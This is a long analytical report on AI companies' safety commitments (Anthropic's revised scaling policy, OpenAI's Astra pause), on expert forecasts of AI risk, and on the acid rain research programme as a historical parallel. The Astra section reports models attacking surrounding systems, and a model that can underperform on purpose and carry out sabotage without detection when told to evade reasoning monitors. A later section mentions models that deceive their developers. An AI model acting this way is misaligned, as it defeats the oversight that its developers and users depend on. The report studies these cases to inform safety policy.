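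In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4, which are aimed mainly at people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. The company added *classifiers*, programs that screen user inputs and model outputs, and tightened the security of the model's weights.

Anthropic did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold. In a February post on its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models by then passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

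The commitment worked as a safety measure. Anthropic says that its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers and that it could afford the protections. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic admits that this mostly failed, and the admission is more credible because it counts against the company's own idea. The hope failed because a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking others to act.

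It matters a great deal that the protections were not very burdensome. A company can accept adding some classifiers because of a false alarm, but it would find it far harder to stop training for a year on evidence this unclear.

Anthropic also narrowed its security standard in the same month that it had to comply. On 14 May 2025, it removed from the standard attacks by sophisticated insiders, such as employees working for a foreign government. It said the weapons threat involves large numbers of people getting around the safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a trick that works on the public model than through theft. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic made the change for that reason or because it had run out of time.

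### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy implied that it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Even the first version of the promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Karnofsky's 2024 primer had recommended such an escape clause for early voluntary commitments.

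Karnofsky led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic would pause on its own, and that the company was responsible for that impression. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

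Anthropic's main reason was competition. If one developer stops while others carry on, it argues, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. It also doubted that it could meet its own future standards alone. The research organisation RAND had found that the highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable governments, was "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a statement in which the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

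Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what rivals are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
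| Every competitor with such a model has strong protections | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor with weak protections is close behind or ahead | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

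Anthropic expects something like the last situation, since it rewrote the policy to prepare for it, but its promises to delay do not cover that case.

They also apply only to highly capable models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold.

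Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions, in place of its earlier commitment to pause. The company must explain in the report how large the remaining risks are and why it thinks the benefits justify them. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and a separate trust must approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments.

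Under the original design, a company that had not built the protections had to wait, but the new policy will usually allow it to continue if it explains its reasons. Even the best-known voluntary limit has therefore become much closer to a duty to disclose information.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later changed their minds. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think keeping the promise while relying on the escape clause would have given it a reason to play down the risk its models added. They prefer a company to be open about what it will not do, and they value the Risk Reports because these also cover some models unavailable to the public. They still worry that competitors will copy the weaker promise without the extra disclosure. They also argue that a company which thinks it cannot stop alone should push harder for regulation than Anthropic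 has.

### The Astra pause

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, as defined in its framework, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It told the public the next day, although the state did not require it to. A year earlier, California had removed from SB 53 a duty to report such a finding.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

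OpenAI's framework then required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But the company was already holding back work because of the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| After the July attack | Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet; paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
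| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules; required monitoring wherever Astra acted as an agent |
| 18 August | Was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many other tasks |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced its conclusion that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The if-then commitment explains only part of the pause. The two-week halt in training followed an accident that no test had predicted. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, only "High". Its models first did serious damage at a level below its Critical threshold, so a company that waited for that threshold would have acted too late.

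The delay was still costly, though OpenAI has not given a total figure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. When an alert is among the most serious, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and are expected to stop the work if they cannot.

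By September OpenAI had better evidence. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had broken out of a well-defended browser and taken control of the machine running it. In another test it had combined several unknown flaws in an operating system to gain full control. This evidence resolved the doubt within four weeks, which years of work on biological risk had not done. Hacking tests are quick and require no laboratory work.

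OpenAI released Astra while the danger remained, judging that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the public version to defensive tasks such as checking code for weaknesses. A small group of testers got the advanced hacking abilities first, with access for other defenders to follow. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. A monitor could also stop tasks in progress, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned users the monitor might interrupt legitimate work.

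OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face attack. It gave models very difficult hacking problems and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures in its alignment tests does not show that a model will be reliable in other settings.

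Monitoring a model's reasoning text is one of the main protections, but it has a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than Sol over the reasoning text that monitors read, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI says these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks security rules less often overall. This offers some reassurance about ordinary use, but less about a future model that hides for its own reasons, which is when the monitors would matter most.

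OpenAI continued to show restraint after releasing Astra, but its limits on hacking work also changed. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported on 29 September that GPT-6.1 would probably be delayed. On 5 November, the company launched a version of Astra built for finding software flaws, according to Riley (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*.

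Astra is the best evidence so far that a company will delay a valuable model when the model meets a condition the company set. It is weaker evidence that a company would accept a long delay, because OpenAI released the model 27 days after announcing its doubts. Nobody yet knows what OpenAI would have done if the safeguards had taken a year.

### Can a company bind itself?

The simplest objection is that the company can change the terms. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. It has repeatedly moved its threshold for automated AI research. Until February, a model that did all the work of an entry-level researcher would have crossed the lower of two thresholds, and Anthropic would then have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The February policy dropped that threshold. In July the company added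 that even a dramatic speed-up from AI would not count if overall progress stayed constant or slowed.

Anthropic defends such changes as learning. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many early tests and protections might look ill-conceived within a year or two, and a company that could never correct them would be stuck with bad rules. Anthropic also publishes a list of changes with each new version, so outsiders can at least see what it has given up. This is a good defence of revision in general, but it doesn't help outsiders tell whether a particular change corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment, especially since Anthropic says that its models have clearly approached some thresholds.

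Vague thresholds make the problem worse. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" well-defended systems without saying how many. Its experts tested Astra on a browser and an operating system, and the company reasonably decided that the results were enough. A less cautious company could have argued that two systems are not "many" and carried on. Karnofsky's limit evals would leave less room for interpretation because the hardest test would be agreed in advance. Anthropic has moved the other way. It now considers lists of required protections for future models too rigid and prefers that developers make "strong arguments" for safety, though it concedes that developers may judge such arguments very differently.

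The objection about competitors is harder to answer, because it comes from the companies themselves. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI did slow down alone six months later, which suggests the two executives were too pessimistic about short delays, though they may well be right about long ones. Williams and Freund add that a real pause might have drawn public attention to the problem and made collective action easier, whereas a report that admits to high risk while defending a release is unlikely to do so.

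Some critics think the conditions have already been met. They argue that a commitment written in 2020 might well have required companies to stop if a model deceived its developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done such things, and the companies have kept building more powerful ones. The usual reply is that nobody made those promises, and that people now understand better which behaviour is dangerous. That is partly true, but Anthropic did write down a condition of this kind. Its first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing.

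Anthropic may have been right about that ability, but a company can make the same argument about any threshold once its models come close, and the people making it will know what they would lose from a delay. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary promises would not be enough in the long run and that regulation should be stricter than the rules companies write for themselves. Anthropic's current policy likewise recommends that third parties decide which developers must prove their models safe and whether the proof is good enough, though no American law yet gives anyone that job.

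## Have the experts moved closer as evidence accumulated?

In spring 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI what they could learn by 2030 that would change their minds. By the participants' own estimates, one of the best answers would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two sides. Later surveys show some convergence on how much AI will matter, but little evidence of convergence on how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

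### What the two camps expected to learn

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The organisers picked both groups for their views, so the results do not show what AI scientists in general think. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and talked in pairs by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

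The main question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate explains little of the fall in the concerned group's estimates. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. Critics of an earlier tournament had suspected that superforecasters did not know the arguments for AI risk. That is a poor explanation here, because each side could summarise the other's case much as the other side would have.

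The organisers and participants wrote about 250 questions that might be settled by 2030, and the participants made forecasts on 33 of them. The question expected to bring the camps closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair, the answer was expected to cut the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single near-term question could explain about 5 to 10 percent of the disagreement.

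The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best questions were about progress in making AI behave as intended, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects or from many of the usual measures of capability, but both would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds.

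### Why one finding would close so little of the gap

The 5 percent figure compares the gap today with the gap a pair can expect once they know the answer. In an invented example, a worried forecaster puts the risk at 25 percent and a sceptic at 1 percent. The worried forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that evaluators will find the dangerous abilities, and the sceptic thinks the chance is 10 percent.

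| | Risk today | If evaluators find the abilities | If they do not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worried forecaster | 25% | 32% | 22% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24 | 29.2 | 21.2 |

An observer who takes the midpoint of the two forecasters' estimates gives a 20 percent chance that evaluators will find the abilities. The expected gap is then 0.2 × 29.2 + 0.8 × 21.2, or 22.8 points, which is 5 percent less than today's. But the gap narrows only if evaluators don't find the abilities. If they do, both forecasters become more worried, and the gap widens because the worried one's estimate rises by more points.

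The expected gap shrinks only because the two forecasters expect different results. If they agreed on the chance of the finding, the expected gap would be the same as today's, as long as the worried forecaster stayed the more worried of the two, because a consistent forecaster's estimate today is already the average of the estimates they might hold later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* says the researchers had hoped for stronger questions, but it makes the related point that if one question could greatly reduce the disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

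Sceptics also have little reason to expect large increases in their own estimates. Someone who puts existential risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it above 1 percent. Even a deadly incident may not change a sceptic's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which contains the study's data and code, includes the example of Eve, who puts the risk at 3 percent. She sees a 15 percent chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, but her estimate of existential risk would stay at 3 percent if it happened. A law that made companies report such an attack would therefore not change her estimate, however quickly they had to report it.

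This forecast covers only single findings, though. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would react to several surprises at once, which is closer to what happened in 2026.

### Closer on how much AI will matter

AI has advanced faster than both groups expected. In the institute's 2022 tournament, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters in 2035. A Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

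The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of asking the panel the same question twice, nine months apart. Panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10.

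| Average forecast | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, mostly because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. They even expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. For example, their median date for a model that succeeds at 80 percent of software tasks lasting eight hours or more is 2028, while the experts' is 2030.

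The averages for experts and superforecasters include only the 264 people who answered both times, so they might have been different if no one had left the panel. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Expecting AI to be important also doesn't mean expecting it to be dangerous, since most people in both groups expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

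Some of the people who expected the fastest progress also moved towards the middle. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes very rapid progress towards AI that outperforms people at almost everything. By that November, three of its authors had pushed back their median dates for such AI, one from 2028 to 2030, one from 2031 to 2035 and one from 2031 to 2033.

Experts still disagree about the outlook for AI capabilities. Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford AI100 report* that Stanford's long-running study of AI found in November that scaling, or building ever larger models, was hitting limits. That month, three researchers known for doubting that AI will quickly transform society wrote that they expected capabilities to keep improving fast.

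### No clear movement on catastrophe

Surveys about catastrophe are hard to compare because their questions differ. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites a survey in which 738 AI experts gave a median estimate of 5 percent for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent put the chance of such an outcome at 10 percent or more. That question assumed that AI would outperform humans at every task. These results cannot show a trend because one is a median and the other is the share of people above a threshold. Researchers who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer such surveys.

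In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. One likely explanation is that people who already worry about AI choose to study its safety. Learning more might also make people more worried, though the sceptics in the 2023 experiment hardly changed their views after reading the main arguments and questioning specialists. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes two camps in the survey, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. LeCun and Bengio still disagree in much the same way.

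The best recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers answers from May and June. The median expert put the chance of AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and at 10 percent if it progressed rapidly. This suggests that much of the panel's uncertainty about risk is uncertainty about how fast AI will progress. Ordinary measures of progress seemed to matter little in the 2023 experiment, but the panel's rapid scenario is far more extreme, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

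Experts and superforecasters are closer on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. The general public put it at 35 percent. A superforecaster can therefore dismiss the risk of extinction and still expect the kind of accident that incident laws are meant to cover.

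The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, described some experts who thought a loss of control implausible and others who thought it likely. The second edition, a year later, still described a similar split, although far more evidence was available by then about what models could do.

### Agreement on disclosure

People who disagree about risk can still agree on policy. One sceptic in the 2023 experiment wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity, because both were far too high.

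Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the writers of *AI 2027*, disagreed about SB 1047. About two weeks after Newsom vetoed it, they published a joint proposal, reprinted as the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wanted developers to:

- tell the public when a model first reaches a major capability named in the developer's own safety plan;
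- publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow;
- publish their *safety cases*, the arguments for why their models will not cause a catastrophe, with redactions where necessary.

Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted whistleblower protections based on those in SB 1047. Regulators would not have to approve the safety cases, but outside scientists could criticise them. The two chose transparency because they thought it had fewer downsides than other rules and could win wider support. They still asked for more than California later required, since the final SB 53 had no duty to report newly reached danger thresholds.

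In November 2025 Kokotajlo and two other *AI 2027* authors issued a statement with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to change society gradually. It followed a workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements between the camps about the next few years and were surprised to find none. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, all five say that the law should require developers to be open about their safety measures. They also want independent auditors to evaluate models during and after training, legal protection for outside researchers and more technical expertise in government.

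The statement goes beyond disclosure at one point, where all five say that nobody should let current AI systems control critical systems on their own. That would be a substantive limit, and they agreed on it despite disagreeing about the long term.

Experts who support transparency do not necessarily want it for the same purpose. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues that published safety frameworks would help policymakers decide whether further regulation is needed. In the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, from July 2026, transparency supports a deal between the United States and China in which neither side has to trust the other. The plan discusses who should have real-time access to data centres, which goes much further than publishing a safety framework on a company website.

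In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Bommasani, a lead writer of California's expert report. The three call AI transformative but expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than the technology improves. They want evidence about AI's progress and effects, reform of institutions, and much more work on society's resilience. Calling AI transformative is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier view, because their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, had already counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

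They now plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, which would be a step towards recursive self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Future results could matter to both camps, because Kapoor and Narayanan have acknowledged that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

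### What changed people's minds

People who have explained a change of view have usually cited public evidence. In 2025, de Neufville argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thought they were close, citing open mathematical problems that models had solved and a public forecasting tournament in which AI agents held five of the top ten places.

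Independent tests and companies' voluntary choices also gave forecasters evidence. In April 2026 the panel's experts predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 percent success. Less than three weeks later, METR published a result of just over three hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some panelists took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived.

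None of these people cited a report that a law had required. This is weak evidence against such reports, because the panel answered before the Hugging Face break-in became public and before the EU could enforce its duties on frontier developers. California's incident reports are also confidential, so outside experts could not have changed their minds by reading them. Some panelists cited the EU's AI Act when predicting when a government would first block a release, but they cited its power to restrict a model rather than any information it had produced. The median forecast was a 50 percent chance of such a block by 2030.

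## Acid rain: ten years of research before a limit

The duties on AI developers are too new to show whether gathering evidence leads to a decision. The United States tried a similar approach when scientists disagreed about acid rain. In 1980 Congress created a ten-year research programme, the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), which spent roughly half a billion dollars. Congress limited the pollution that causes acid rain in November 1990, and the programme published its final assessment the following year.

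### What the scientists disagreed about

Coal-burning power stations and smelters release sulphur dioxide, which turns into sulphuric acid in the air and comes down in rain, snow or dry particles. Nitrogen oxides from engines and furnaces form nitric acid in much the same way. Power companies had built tall chimneys to reduce pollution nearby, but the wind then carried it hundreds of kilometres.

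*Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, 2019) compared seven scientific assessments of acid rain published in North America and Europe between 1976 and 1981. All seven agreed that acid rain was largely man-made and that the pollution travelled long distances, and they broadly agreed that it damaged lakes. None of the five that discussed forests found enough evidence of harm to them. The assessments differed most on whether scientists could link acid rain in one region to emissions in another. The European ones concluded that they could, while the North American ones either didn't address the question or found too little evidence.

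This mattered for the talks on an air pollution treaty that the United States and Canada began around the same time. Riordan, who took part as an official of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes them in *Acid Deposition*. Both sides agreed that sulphur from the air had acidified a few hundred American lakes and about 100 Canadian ones. But researchers had mostly studied places with known problems. The Canadians wanted to extrapolate from these lakes to all the others in the region. The Americans refused, because soils varied and nearby smelters might have acidified some of the lakes.

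The Canadians also proposed a target of 20 kilograms of sulphate per hectare per year, which they believed would protect all but the most sensitive lakes. The Americans pointed to Scandinavian lakes that were acidic at half that level and preferred to estimate how many lakes would be acidic at each of several levels. This was arguably better science, but it gave the negotiators no number to agree on, and the talks broke down in 1982.

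Schindler (1992), in *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border*, gives a less innocent explanation, that the Reagan administration replaced experienced American scientists on the negotiating team with little-known junior ones, almost all of whom doubted that acid rain was a problem. Schindler, an ecologist in Canada, was one of the programme's fiercest critics.

### Who wanted more research

Politicians' views of the science closely matched their states' interests. Members of Congress from New England, New York, Minnesota and Wisconsin wanted power stations to cut their emissions. President Reagan and members from several midwestern states with large deposits of high-sulphur coal opposed this. They argued that controls could cost $4 billion a year for up to 20 years, that the effect of earlier cuts was not yet clear, and that nobody knew how many lakes acid rain had damaged. Some western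 states, which could sell low-sulphur coal, supported the cuts.

The coal company Consol, making the industry's case, warned that hasty controls based on incomplete data could burden consumers, hold back industry and give "a false sense of security" if they were the wrong ones. It considered existing rules more than adequate "during an interim period of investigation".

Delay was only one motive for the research. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York, a state with many acidified lakes, had called for a large study, and scientists and government agencies welcomed the money. Riordan explains that supporters of controls set conditions when the programme expanded in 1983 and 1984. Their opponents had to show why each gap in knowledge mattered to policy, the researchers had to have a reasonable chance of narrowing it within five to ten years, and the government had to pay for the work. These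 conditions were sensible, but they did not specify what Congress would do once it had the answers.

The U.S. Code's *Acid Precipitation Act of 1980* (1994) required the research programme to report to the president and Congress every January and to make periodic recommendations. Congress did not have to respond, and the act gave no agency new power to regulate, so power stations could go on polluting under the existing rules if Congress did nothing.

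The EPA could have tried to act without a new law. In January 1981 its outgoing head, Douglas Costle, said there was enough evidence to use the Clean Air Act's clause on pollution that harms other countries. The Reagan administration didn't use it.

### The quarrel over the 1987 assessment

Congress authorised $50 million for the whole decade, but by 1987 the programme was spending $85.6 million a year. According to GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987), a review by Congress's audit office, the programme's first assessment was due in 1985. It appeared two years late. The director, J. Laurence Kulp, a geochemist from the timber company Weyerhaeuser, had heavily revised a draft prepared under his predecessor. In his summary, he concluded that acid rain appeared to have acidified "some" lakes and that no abrupt change was likely at current pollution levels.

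Much of the dispute was over which lakes to count as acidic. Chemists measure acidity on the pH scale, where a one-point drop means ten times as much acid. Kulp's summary counted a lake as acidic only if its pH was 5 or lower, but Canadian government scientists used a threshold of 6 because biological damage begins around there. Schindler had deliberately acidified a Canadian lake from pH 6.5 to 5.05, and his team found that this would eliminate about a third of its species. Under Kulp's threshold, that lake would not have counted as acidic. The programme replied that it was listing acidic lakes, not defining damage. This was technically fair, but a legislator reading the summary could easily miss the difference.

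Even the word "some" resulted from a dispute between agencies, in which the Department of Energy objected to "most" and "many". John Malanchuk, who helped write the chapter on lakes, recalled that the EPA would ask for a change and the Department of Energy would then ask him to reverse it. The programme needed agreement from departments with opposing interests, although it did not depend on coal companies for its evidence.

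*NAPAP releases interim assessment* reported that environmentalists attacked the assessment as a political document. Canada's environment minister called it "voodoo science". Kulp resigned soon after it came out. Oppenheimer and colleagues found that he had copied almost all of the summary word for word from the conclusions of the scientific chapters. The critics' best complaint was therefore that his selection stressed what scientists did not know.

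### What the programme found

Kulp's successor, James Mahoney, opened the work to outside reviewers, and the final reports ran to more than 6,000 pages. The table compares their main findings with what scientists already knew.

| Question | Early 1980s | Final reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many lakes and streams are acidic? | Several hundred known lakes, total unknown | 4 percent of lakes and 8 percent of streams in sensitive regions |
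| Is acid rain the cause? | Yes, for many of the lakes studied | Yes, for 75 percent of acidic lakes and 47 percent of acidic streams in the eastern US |
| Does it harm forests? | Possible but unproven | No widespread damage, but it adds to other stresses in some places |
| Would lower emissions mean less acid rain? | Probably in proportion, over large areas and long periods | Yes, halving emissions would nearly halve the sulphur that falls |

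The lake survey answered the question that had divided American and Canadian scientists in 1982. Another study used fossil algae in lake mud to estimate the past acidity of lakes in New York's Adirondack mountains. It showed that many had acidified during the 20th century and that the timing fitted acid rain better than changes in land use. The power companies' research institute had started this study, which shows that industry-funded research can produce evidence against the industry's interests.

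But the findings did not bring the two political camps together. The Bangor Daily News' *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster* reported that both supporters and critics of steep cuts embraced the final draft. Reason's *No Pap* (1990) said it contained something to upset everyone. Four percent can seem small to someone in Ohio who will pay for the cuts, and large to someone in New York whose lake has lost its fish. Kulp still thought the damage was too small to justify the 1990 law. Riordan had predicted this difficulty, writing that even an exact count of acidic lakes would leave politicians to decide how much the lakes were worth.

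### The limit of 1990

The politics changed when George H. W. Bush, who became president in 1989, and George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader from Maine, both pushed for controls. Oppenheimer and colleagues conclude that the new administration knew little more about acid rain than its predecessor had a few years earlier, but considered that knowledge sufficient.

The Clean Air Act Amendments, which Bush signed on 15 November 1990, required the country to cut its yearly sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. The choice of 10 million was mainly political. Mahoney had argued for 12 million, and Malanchuk heard people say that the number had to have two digits to satisfy Canada. But the 10 million figure was scientifically defensible, and a 1981 National Academy of Sciences report had proposed a cut of about half.

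Most of the reduction came from a permanent cap on emissions from power plants, eventually 8.95 million tons a year. The program covered 110 of the dirtiest plants starting in 1995, and nearly all fossil-fuel plants starting in 2000. The government gave each plant *allowances*, each of which permitted one ton of sulphur dioxide. A plant could use them, sell them or save them for later. It had to measure its emissions continuously, and for every ton it emitted without an allowance, it owed a $2,000 fine and had to offset that ton the next year.

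Suppose two plants each emit 10,000 tons and receive 6,000 allowances. The first can cut emissions for $100 a ton and the second for $500. If each cuts 4,000 tons, the total cost is $2.4 million. If the first cuts 8,000 tons instead and sells its 4,000 spare allowances to the second, the total cost is $800,000. Total emissions are 12,000 tons either way.

### Too late, or useful anyway?

One argument against the programme is that its most ambitious computer model had no practical influence on the size of the emissions cuts. The Regional Acid Deposition Model was meant to show how emissions in one place affected acid rain in another, but it arrived two years late, in January 1989. GAO's *RADM Helps Focus Acid Rain Debate* reported that the programme's own experts thought existing models were good enough to guide the first phase of cuts. The new model's main result matched a National Research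 Council committee's 1983 conclusion.

*Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls*, an evaluation from Carnegie Mellon University, found that the programme's estimates of costs and benefits, which legislators most needed to compare, also had important gaps. In March 1990 Kenneth Arrow, an economist on the programme's oversight board whose work on irreversible choices helped found the theory of when to wait, asked whether it was too late to bring in other people to write the assessment. The board's chair, Milton Russell, had complained that the researchers discussed narrow scientific issues and ignored the wider questions for policy. In *NAPAP*, Russell later judged the programme only partially successful. Schindler called it a mediocre return on a very large investment.

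Participants reply that the publication date matters less than it seems. Mahoney attended White House discussions while officials were drafting the bill, and said he was "very well heard". Malanchuk could not name one discovery that settled the matter, but thought the accumulated evidence supported the 10-million-ton cut. Johnson's *Confronting Acid Rain* goes further, presenting the programme as a model of cooperation between scientists and government.

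The best evidence for the participants' view is in the 1990 law. Many plants' allowances were calculated using emission rates from the programme's inventory of 1985 emissions. The finding that acid rain decreases roughly in line with emissions also supported a national market, because trading was then unlikely to undo the benefit over a large region. The programme therefore helped make the limit workable. But compiling an inventory doesn't take ten years, and the 1983 committee had already reached much the same conclusion about emissions.

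The programme is harder to credit with making the limit cheap. It predicted the sulphur cuts would cost $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year, but later estimates were $1 billion to $2 billion. Much of the saving came from emissions trading and from falling rail charges, which made low-sulphur western coal cheaper in the Midwest. Waiting may still have kept the cost down, because Congress might well have required expensive filters at every large plant if it had acted in the early 1980s.

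### What the delay cost

In *A Fresh Look at the Benefits and Costs of the US Acid Rain Program* (2005), Chestnut and Mills estimated that by 2010 the cuts would bring benefits of $122 billion a year and cost about $3 billion a year, including the cost of cutting nitrogen oxides. Most of the benefit comes from fewer early deaths, because sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that people inhale. At about $6 million per death avoided, a typical value in American regulation at the time, this suggests somewhat under 20,000 deaths avoided a year.

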